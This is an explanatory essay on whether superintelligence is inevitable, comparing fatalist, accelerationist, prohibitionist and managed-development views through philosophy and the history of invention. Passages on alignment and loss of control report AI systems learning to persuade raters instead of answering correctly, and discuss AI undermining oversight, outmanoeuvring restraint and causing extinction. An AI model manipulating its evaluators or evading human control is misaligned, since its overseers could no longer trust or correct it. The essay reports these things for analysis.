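# Is superintelligence inevitable, and can humans change its course? Fatalism, acceleration, prohibition and managed development compared

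## Superintelligence and the four positions on its future

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Safe Superintelligence have said they intend to build it. People disagree about whether governments, companies or voters can still change whether and how this happens, and about what they should do if they can.

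Four positions dominate the argument. Fatalists hold that someone will build superintelligence whatever people choose. Accelerationists want it built as fast as possible, or nearly so. Prohibitionists want a ban, either permanent or lasting until stated conditions are met. Advocates of managed development would let development continue, with safety knowledge and public institutions determining its pace and conditions.

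### The basic terms

Superintelligence is usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Machines have long outdone people at single tasks, but the definition requires much broader ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went in three days from knowing nothing about the game to playing it better than any human, according to *The Problem* (2024). That work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. AlphaGo Zero does not meet the definition because it could only play Go.

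Writers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports that some experts mean a system more intelligent than the brightest individuals, while others mean one more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A machine could outperform every individual scientist without outperforming the scientific community as a whole, let alone the governments and armies that might try to switch it off. Predictions that humans would lose any contest with a superintelligence tend to assume the stronger definition.

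Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent using the cognitive tests that psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore be using different definitions.

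MIRI expects AI to spend hardly any time at the human level before surpassing it. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. A system that could do AI research could also improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". The hardware comparison shows that AI has room to improve beyond the human level, but not how fast it would do so. Bengio and colleagues list shortages of data or energy among the things that could slow progress. In recent work, Bostrom declines to draw a sharp line between AGI and superintelligence.

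Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. This is difficult partly because a company, its customers and the rest of society may intend different things. Even when they agree, training can produce a system that does something else. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and the systems became better at persuading the raters but not at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

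Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions have major consequences. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, because its operators may notice the fault and shut it down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe cases: the system has abilities that could undermine oversight, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computing or an energy grid. The propensity could come from misalignment or from a person instructing the system to evade control. People could also lose control more slowly, without any resistance from the AI, by relying on it for too many decisions.

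Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Whether, when, who, what kind and in what order

Here, the trajectory of superintelligence means the answers to five questions: whether anyone builds it, when, who builds it, what kind they build, and which other technologies come first. People often treat an argument that settles one of these questions as if it addressed all five.

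Most proposals try to change when superintelligence is built, and few try to change whether it is built at all. One exception is the bill for a permanent ban that US Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Bostrom (2026) also treats the date as the thing to choose in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk of catastrophe, but people will meanwhile die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

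One company, one government or several of them could build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly and openly, instead of racing each other in secret as they do today. Who builds it matters a great deal if the first builder could dominate everyone else, and much less if latecomers can catch up.

*What kind* covers both whether the system is aligned and whether it is an agent at all. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between agents that take over whole jobs and tools that assist human workers is a false one, because the agents will be far more competitive. They run Mechanize, a company working to automate the entire economy. Some safety researchers are instead trying to build non-agentic systems, which could help oversee less trustworthy ones. Bengio and colleagues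 describe attempts to do this by separating the ability to predict from the pursuit of goals.

The remaining question is whether people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first, assumes that they can. Barnett and colleagues deny this outright, claiming that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answered them in *Technocalvinism*, an essay whose title compares their view to the doctrine of predestination. He holds that differential development is achievable.

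Their position is about as sweeping a denial of human choice as the debate contains, but it still leaves the timing partly open. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and say that barriers will only delay its arrival. A ten-year delay would matter if alignment research makes progress in that time, or if, as Bostrom stresses, some 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bengio and colleagues write that the trajectory of general-purpose AI "is not fixed" and depends on the choices of developers, governments and communities. The two camps could nearly agree that people can affect the timing, but not that they can affect the order or kind of development.

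### The four positions

Sorting the positions by what each predicts and what each recommends gives this:

| Position | What will happen | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Someone will build superintelligence, whatever people choose. | Silent. The view does not say whether the result is good or how to act. |
| Accelerationism | Developers can build it soon, and the likely benefits outweigh the risks of haste. | Build it as fast as possible, or nearly so. |
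| Prohibitionism | Built with anything like present methods, it would probably end in disaster; governments can prevent that. | Ban it, permanently or until stated conditions are met. |
| Managed development | It may well arrive, but people can change its pace, its builders and its safety. | Let building go on at a pace and under conditions that safety knowledge and public institutions set. |

Fatalism has nothing in the right-hand column. It is a forecast, while the other three are recommendations that rest on forecasts, and so a person can hold it together with a recommendation. ("Inevitable" has several senses, and how much fatalism rules out depends on which one a fatalist has in mind.)

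Barnett and colleagues are fatalists and accelerationists at once. Their essay argues first that full automation is inevitable and then, under a separate heading, that it is desirable, because of the material abundance and the medical cures it would bring. They see that the second claim does not follow from the first: a reader who accepts the inevitability, they grant, might still want to delay. (Their subject is the automation of all human jobs, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, but the argument from competition would carry over.)

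Fatalism also combines with managed development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* says that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *AI 2040* calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", whereas its predecessor, *AI 2027*, was a prediction.

The border between prohibition and managed development is even less clear. The Future of Life Institute asks for a ban that would end once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting *AI 2040*, describe a development plan that also includes a ban. Under it, the United States and China would make a verified deal to prohibit runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a decade of cautious work on alignment. The main difference is that under the conditional ban nobody may proceed until the case for safety has been made, whereas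 under the plan companies keep advancing within limits. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a treaty of unlimited duration, seem on Bostrom's reading to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

The labels are contested, and people often apply "accelerationist" to others' views rather than their own. For many settings of the model in Bostrom's paper, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which combines the speed of accelerationism with the caution of managed development. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He says the same of a recent paper by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

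### Another way to sort the experts: three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion differently, by the outcome each camp predicts.

According to the *dominance doctrine*, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. The reasoning is that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead keeps growing and rivals cannot close it. The leader then uses the same systems to develop military technology, such as cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or defences that stop nuclear missiles, until it can easily neutralise any opponent. This position is called a "decisive strategic advantage". The doctrine assumes that the builders keep control of their systems.

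Believers in the *extinction doctrine* largely accept the same view of speed and power but reject that last assumption. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, that a superintelligence would outmanoeuvre any attempt to restrain it, and that most goals it might have would lead it to take resources that humans need to survive. They most often predict extinction, though the doctrine also covers permanent subjugation and the collapse of civilisation.

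The *replacement doctrine* is the loosest of the three. Its holders expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the basic order of states and markets. They expect that no country will conquer the rest, that humanity will survive, and that people will remain in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Within those bounds, their predictions vary widely, from smooth retraining to mass unemployment.

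The camps are far apart on the risk of extinction. Amadori and colleagues reproduce personal estimates of it, including 0 per cent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and above 95 per cent from Yudkowsky.

These doctrines answer a different question from the four positions, and holding one does not determine which policy a person supports. Someone who expects the first builder to dominate may want their own country to race, or may want to stop every country, including by force. Someone who expects extinction will usually favour a ban, but could also believe that no ban would hold and become a fatalist. Bostrom is also hard to place in the taxonomy, because he accepts that the chance of catastrophe may be high but thinks that, for people now alive, the gamble is often worth taking. Some people fit more than one category. Amodei appears as a source for the dominance doctrine, as an embodiment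 of the replacement doctrine, and in the list of risk estimates with a 10 to 25 per cent chance of disaster. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge.

Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti work at ControlAI, a campaign group that says it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and staff on the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour work at Conjecture, an AI company in London. These affiliations do not discredit the paper's classification of positions, because it quotes its opponents extensively and by name. They may, however, help explain a gap in the paper, which presents a superintelligence that stays under control mainly as a route to one actor's domination of the world and hardly at all as something that many people might share.

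### Where AI stands in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Later models have gone well past that mark. OpenAI released one of them, Astra, on 3 September 2026, the same day Sanders announced the bill for a permanent ban. Axios described the senator as the first prominent American politician to call for one. In July the AI Futures Project had published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing. On 10 November it published a forecast update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The 2027 date is for the process expected to produce superintelligence, so the two dates refer to slightly different events. The forecasters also advocate a slowdown.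 But if they are even roughly right, a ban or slowdown meant to precede the explosion would have to take effect within about a year.

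## What it means to call a technology inevitable

A technology is inevitable if nobody can prevent it. Whether that is true of superintelligence depends on who "nobody" covers and on how long they would have to hold out. People use the word for at least five different claims:

- *Logical fatalism*: it is already true that someone will build superintelligence, and so no one can stop it.
- *Causal determinism*: past events and the laws of nature together settle whether anyone builds it.
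- *Eventual inevitability*: someone will build it at some time, provided that research goes on.
- *Inevitability within n years*: nobody can keep it from arriving by a stated date.
- *Inevitability relative to an agent*: a particular company or state cannot prevent it, though all of them together could.

A fatalist about superintelligence might have any of these in mind. They need very different evidence, and most of them are weaker than fatalism.

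### Arguments from truth and from causes

Logical fatalism goes back to Aristotle, whose example was a sea battle. Applied to superintelligence, the argument starts with one person predicting today that someone will build it before 2100, and another predicting that no one will. One of them is right. If it is the first, that prediction is true now, so something about the present state of the world must make it true. Nobody can change the present state of the world, and therefore nobody can prevent superintelligence.

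The weak step in the argument is the move from a true prediction to a present fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* explains, a prediction can be true because of the state of the world at the time it is about, which includes what people go on to do. To be able to prevent superintelligence, people would then need only the power to act differently, and if they did, the prediction would have been false all along. They would not need to turn a true prediction into a false one, which is impossible. Cicero remarked in *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC) that people who call the future unchangeable on these grounds are only explaining what words mean.

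Another problem with the argument is that if no one ever builds superintelligence, the same reasoning shows that its absence was always inevitable.

Causal determinism is a more serious thesis, and philosophers now usually distinguish it from fatalism. For a determinist, the decisions of engineers, investors and legislators are among the causes of what happens. A determinist can consistently believe that a treaty will stop superintelligence and that earlier events made the signing of that treaty certain. Philosophers have long disputed whether decisions with such causes are free. According to Cicero, the Greek philosopher Carneades argued that if everything follows from earlier causes, nothing is in our power. The Stoic Chrysippus had compared a person to a roller, which needs a push to start but then rolls because of its own nature. Neither view gives any reason to think superintelligence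 is more likely to be built than not.

Writing about AI sometimes leaves out the human decisions that shape its development. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of two essays on AGI, describes how dividing history into named Ages makes AGI look like the next in a series rather than the outcome of recent investment decisions. Determinism doesn't justify leaving those decisions out, because they are causes too.

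### The idle argument

If the future is settled, there may seem to be no point in trying to change it. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero gives a medical version. If you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to, and whichever it is will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. He adds that the argument also works without the word "fate", if we suppose that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

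If the argument is applied to superintelligence instead of recovery, it implies that campaigning for a ban is pointless. It also implies that engineers at AI companies have no reason to work on superintelligence, since it will arrive, or fail to arrive, whether or not they do.

Chrysippus replied by distinguishing two kinds of fated event. Some are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Others are "condestinate", or fated together with the actions that bring them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it makes no sense to add that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor.

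This reply works without any belief in fate, because an event that will happen would not necessarily happen whatever anyone did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about exactly where the version of the argument without "fate" goes wrong. Fatalism may cause other problems for people deciding what to do.

Superintelligence would be condestinate (fated only together with the actions that bring it about) if anything is, because nobody can train an AI system without chips, electricity and staff. But Chrysippus shows only that actions can matter, and some patients have illnesses that no doctor can treat. A fatalist could claim that superintelligence is similarly unavoidable, but would then need evidence that the outcome does not depend on the choices people might actually make. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls "barely coherent" the literal view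 that the future will be as it will be "whatever we think or do". For a technology, that view is plainly false, because the technology would not arrive if everyone stopped building it.

Something close to idle reasoning appeared in the US Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, reports that industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. It finds the same belief behind Senator Richard Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." His forecast may well be right. But Blumenthal is a legislator, and legislators' decisions help determine whether a pause happens, much as a patient's decision about calling a doctor can affect whether the patient lives.

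### The technological completion conjecture

A more careful case for inevitability concerns the long run. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed his technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The "if" clause is about research in general, and it fails only if science and technology more or less stop. The "then" clause has no date and concerns capabilities rather than particular inventions, so humanity could satisfy it by reaching the same capability along a different route. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* has a looser version that covers *all* technological capabilities the laws of physics allow, not only important basic ones.

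Bostrom illustrates the idea with sand pouring into a large but finite box. The box is the space of obtainable capabilities and the sand is research effort. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. He expects this because researchers may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

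He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people try. Or an important capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. He also allows that someone could accept the conjecture, which applies only if research continues, and still expect research to stop before it has produced every important capability.

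The first possible barrier is difficulty. Some philosophers, including John Searle and Colin McGinn, have doubted that non-biological intelligence is possible at all; *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) classes them as "strong" sceptics. If they are right, superintelligent AI is not a possible technology and the conjecture does not apply to it. If it is possible, a long series of hard steps would only delay it. Bostrom argues that only a special kind of difficulty could block it permanently, such as an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. The difficulty would also have to block every route. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses four routes from AGI: making AGI systems larger, finding new paradigms, combining many agents into a collective, and having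 AI improve AI. Listing these routes does not prove that any of them leads to superintelligence, and the paper stresses how uncertain predictions of progress remain. But companies already develop AI largely by trial and error, so a barrier of Bostrom's kind looks unlikely.

That leaves the possibility that people could build superintelligence and never do, which is what a permanent ban is for. A ban on superintelligence alone would not make the antecedent false, because research on medicine, materials and everything else would carry on. If the ban ended after fifty or five hundred years and someone then built superintelligence, it would only have postponed the consequent, and the conjecture would be unharmed. If the ban held for ever, and no other technology supplied the same capability, the conjecture would be false. To break the antecedent, governments would have to stop research in general,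 which is far more than a ban on superintelligence requires. (Human extinction would break it too.)

Bostrom lists four difficulties with expecting humanity to permanently give up technological development beyond some level. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and longer. And whatever made this possible, such as global surveillance or mind-control technology, must not itself transform the human condition. Bostrom was writing about technology in general. A ban on one technology would need much less unwillingness, since people could keep making progress elsewhere, but that progress would also make the banned technology steadily easier to build.

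A technology can be bound to arrive eventually even if a ban would probably delay it for decades. Suppose a ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It is more likely than not to last 68 years, but has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small, the ban eventually fails with probability one. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, the ban may never fail. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent and each year falls to 99 per cent of its previous value, the ban has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom similarly argues that civilisations that swing between growth and collapse will eventually break out of the pattern unless their chance of doing so falls towards zero quickly enough. He thinks complete stasis might last longer, for example under a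 very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance. Making a ban permanent in this way would have serious drawbacks, and it runs into his fourth difficulty.

Even if the conjecture is true, obtaining a capability does not imply using it. How this applies to superintelligence depends on what counts as having the capability. If it means *knowing how* to build a superintelligent system, humanity could have that knowledge for centuries without using it, and a permanent ban would be compatible with the conjecture. If it means having a working system, someone must already have built one, and the main decision, whether to build it, has already been made. The conjecture supports the stronger forecast only on the second reading.

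### By when, and for whom

Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future, and almost anything will happen given enough time. He proposes "*n*-inevitable" instead, meaning inevitable within *n* years. Someone might claim, for instance, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Anything that is 10-inevitable is also 100-inevitable, but the reverse does not hold. People who argue from the distant future to the present wrongly assume that what is inevitable eventually is also inevitable soon.

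He argues that it is a mistake to go from "it will happen eventually" to "so we should build it now", and compares this to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" The comparison is loaded, because most people want to put off death. If a cure for cancer were certain to arrive eventually, hardly anyone would conclude that it should arrive late. In both cases, we can't infer the best date for an event from the fact that it is certain to happen. Accelerationists therefore also need the premise that earlier is better, as Barnett and colleagues concede, and many accelerationists do argue for it.

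Borretti also denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. By his count there are effectively two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and each advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. A small group of specialists moves between the leading laboratories, and only the United States and China are in the race. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea managed to build. The exact number of companies matters little to his argument, because governments would still know where to look if there were five. Because the work is so concentrated, a few governments could stop it, at least while it stays so expensive, but that does not mean they will.

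A prediction with a date can be proved wrong. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bostrom noted in 2009 that the expected date had been receding by about a year every year. Today's forecasters have far more capable systems to extrapolate from, so the old misses are weak evidence about whether superintelligence is likely soon. They are a better reason to distrust anyone who is certain. Fisher and Severini similarly distinguish "strong" believers such as Vinge, who consider a radical transformation by technology inevitable, from "weak" ones such as Bostrom, who consider it probable. Forecasters who give a high probability may also already be assuming that nobody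 will intervene. The AI Futures Project's date of 2030, for instance, is based on the assumption that governments do nothing.

"Inevitable" also needs a *for whom*. Suppose that five companies each have a 60 per cent chance of building superintelligence within ten years, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. If one company gives up, it is 1 − 0.4⁴, still about 97 per cent. If all five give up and nobody replaces them, it is zero. Each company's managers could truthfully say that they cannot prevent superintelligence, and it would still be false that the five together cannot. (The numbers are invented, and independence is doubtful. If the companies share people and methods as Borretti describes, a leader that stopped might slow down its followers as well.)

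Fisher and Severini argue that confidence that AI will be transformative creates competitive pressure to develop it first. A company that thinks its rivals are certain to build superintelligence has a reason to hurry, and when it does, its rivals have more reason to hurry too.

### Which sense each argument needs

The argument from convergent invention, that inventions arrive whatever people choose, can support the claims that a technology will arrive eventually and that no single inventor or company can prevent it. Showing that it will arrive within ten years also requires evidence of how soon the next inventor would have followed. The argument from rivalry starts from the premise that one company or state cannot stop a technology alone. It supports fatalism only if the rivals also cannot stop together. If governments restrained a valuable technology for several decades, that would be a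 counterexample to the claim that nobody can delay one for that long, but the technology could still be inevitable eventually. An engineer who says that someone else would build it anyway needs to show only that one person's refusal would not prevent it. The length of the delay still matters, because a week is very different from fifty years.

The practical programmes depend on weaker claims about inevitability. Accelerationists don't have to claim that superintelligence is inevitable if they can show that an early arrival is better. Supporters of a permanent ban have to argue that superintelligence is not inevitable even in the long run, or at least that humanity can know how to build it and never do so. A conditional ban, or a slowdown of the kind *AI 2040* recommends, requires only that governments acting together can delay superintelligence for as long as the safety work takes.

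## The argument that inventions arrive whatever people choose

Barnett and colleagues make the strongest recent case that technology follows a fixed course. They picture technologies as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones: nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Humanity did not design this tree, they argue, and has little say in how it climbs it. Their case for AI has four main premises:

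1. Inventors who know nothing of each other often make the same invention at about the same time.
2. Civilisations that have had no contact develop the same basic technologies.
3. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, the invention soon follows.
4. AI that does whole jobs by itself will outcompete AI that assists human workers.

They use the first three to argue that people do not choose which technologies they get, and the fourth to say which kind of AI is coming. Their argument also depends on the claim that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

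The three have a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company's immediate goal is to supply the realistic environments that developers need to train AI systems. But three of the four premises are historical claims that readers can check for themselves.

### Multiple discovery

There are good examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the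 thirty-ninth.

For a century, sociologists have collected cases in which several people independently made the same discovery or invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so those with a single discoverer are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his cases was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were later made again by other scientists. *Classics in Historiography of Science* concludes that individual genius cannot explain these discoveries.

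Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would still have had telephones at about the same time. It is much weaker evidence that a society could not have chosen to go without an invention. Hall and Héroult worked in the same international scientific culture, and no government was trying to stop either of them, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the law required all inventors to stop.

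Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. Governments can hardly withdraw knowledge once it has spread. They have much more influence over how many people work on a problem, because research takes salaries, equipment and legal permission. A ban on superintelligence would be an attempt to keep the number of investigators too low to meet Merton's second condition.

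Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out everything that nobody discovered. To illustrate with invented averages, suppose that the number of people who independently find each possible invention in some period follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of one. Then 37 per cent of possible inventions have exactly one inventor, 26 per cent have two or more, and 37 per cent have none. A historian who looked only at the successes would find that 42 per cent were multiples, and might not suspect that people had missed more than a third of possible inventions. With an average of three, multiples make up 84 per cent of the successes and people miss only 5 per cent of possible inventions. So if Merton is right that multiples are the rule, missed inventions are probably rare, but only while many people are looking.

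*Human agency at stake*, another reply to Mechanize, accepts that people discover the tech tree rather than forge it. Drawing on Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx, it argues that production has the leading role in history and that the laws of production do not depend on which individuals hold power. If so, rulers are as replaceable as inventors. But showing that whole societies also have no choice requires comparing whole societies, as the second premise does.

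### Isolated civilisations

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues write that both nevertheless had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like design.

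They also list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations converged on, and Drago starts his rebuttal there. People in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya did build raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain the missing carts by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts.

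The llamas add little to his argument, because they lived in the Andes and the toys come from Mesoamerica. Nor does he show that a handcart would have been worth making for people who already had porters. But the second premise combines two claims, that people will invent a thing and that they will put it to practical use, and the example supports only the first. People in the Americas came up with the wheel independently but did not use it for transport. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, humanity would learn how to build it but not build it.

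Other societies managed without technologies that the premise treats as standard. Drago notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, and that people there coordinated by other means. *No True Scotland*, an essay from a series on the history of technological contingency, adds Cahokia in North America, a complex and hierarchical society without writing. It also cites the Neolithic Britons who built Silbury Hill while living at subsistence level, an investment proportionally comparable to a modern megaproject. The similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish are real, but other pairs of societies would look less alike.

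### How soon inventions follow their prerequisites

Barnett and colleagues offer an example from AI for the third premise. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that the compute needed to train a language model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Some gaps have been far longer. In the second century BC the Greeks built a primitive analogue computer to track the heavens, and according to Drago nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete, which he calls the most resilient ever produced, was lost for nearly two millennia. In both cases people had the technology itself, not just the prerequisites, and lost it.

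These cases count against the third premise, but they give little support to the view that people can steer technology. Nobody chose to forget Roman concrete, for example. A fatalist can accept that accidents delay inventions, sometimes for centuries, and still deny that deliberate choices do.

Drago has better evidence for steering in the history of AI. Google published the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, even though that was not the most profitable choice. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. If he is right, GPT-4 followed its prerequisites so quickly partly because a few people made unusual decisions. He concludes that such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. That is harder to establish, since the evidence on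 multiple discovery suggests that another company might have made similar decisions a year or two later.

He also points to renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete with coal and oil, and now it can. This looks like a clear case of people changing the order in which technologies mature, though they did it by speeding one up. Holding a technology back is different because a single defector can undo the effort, while a subsidy can succeed even if most countries contribute nothing.

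The word "prerequisites" is also somewhat vague. If an invention comes late, a determinist can usually find something that was missing, such as a material, a market or a large enough population. The claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites is therefore hard to test unless someone lists the prerequisites beforehand.

### Competition as the mechanism

Even a perfect pattern of convergence would need an explanation. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed one in his academic work on technological determinism. This is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe restated his explanation in February 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

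Between the 1960s and the 1980s, scholars such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul wrote of technology as an autonomous force that carries people along. A later generation, the social constructivists, looked for this force in detailed case studies but instead found people with competing ideas, some of which led nowhere. The bicycle, for example, was not certain to end up looking as it does. By the time Dafoe was a doctoral student, scholars mainly used "technological determinist" as a label for their opponents.

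Dafoe thinks the two sides were answering different questions. At a small scale, the details of a technology depend on who made which decision. Over centuries and across many societies, no one seems to control trends such as taller buildings, faster transport and greater energy use. He also cites the agricultural revolution, which spread even though it probably made the median person's health and welfare worse for a long time. Its spread is hard to explain as the sum of what people were trying to achieve.

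He separates several claims that critics lump together as determinism. *Technological politics* is the claim that people pursue political goals through design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. *Technological momentum* is the claim that a system becomes hard to change once people have built it, as with American cities that spread out to suit the car. Neither claim supports fatalism about superintelligence, because the Paris planners were using technology to control other people, and momentum makes early decisions more important.

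The claim that does support fatalism is one Dafoe calls *military–economic adaptationism*. A new technology gives every group an option it is free to ignore. When one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others either copy that group or lose resources to it. After enough rounds, the surviving societies are those that adopted the effective technologies, whether or not anybody wanted that result. Dafoe agrees with the old saying that technology opens a door but does not force us, and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

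Competition between societies is a better basis for determinism than a list of similar inventions, because it helps predict when societies will converge. They should end up alike where competition is intense and a technology gives a large advantage, but they can differ for a long time where rivals are far away or the advantage is small. Competition also favours whatever makes a society more competitive, which may not be good for its members.

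But large-scale regularities may not determine what happens to one particular technology. Dafoe compares AI's scaling laws, which relate the size of models and the resources used in training to their performance, with Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the density of transistors. Scaling laws help forecasters predict how capable a model of a given size will be, but they do not guarantee that anyone will pay to train it. A technology that its owners cannot control may give them no advantage, in which case competition would push them towards it only while they wrongly expected one.

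Dafoe is not a fatalist. Some people object that talk of inevitability robs citizens of agency. He replies that a naive picture of what is possible wastes citizens' effort, and that they should focus on efforts that the system will not fully counteract. He also believes that a few individuals matter greatly at pivotal moments, and gives this as a reason for working inside an AI company.

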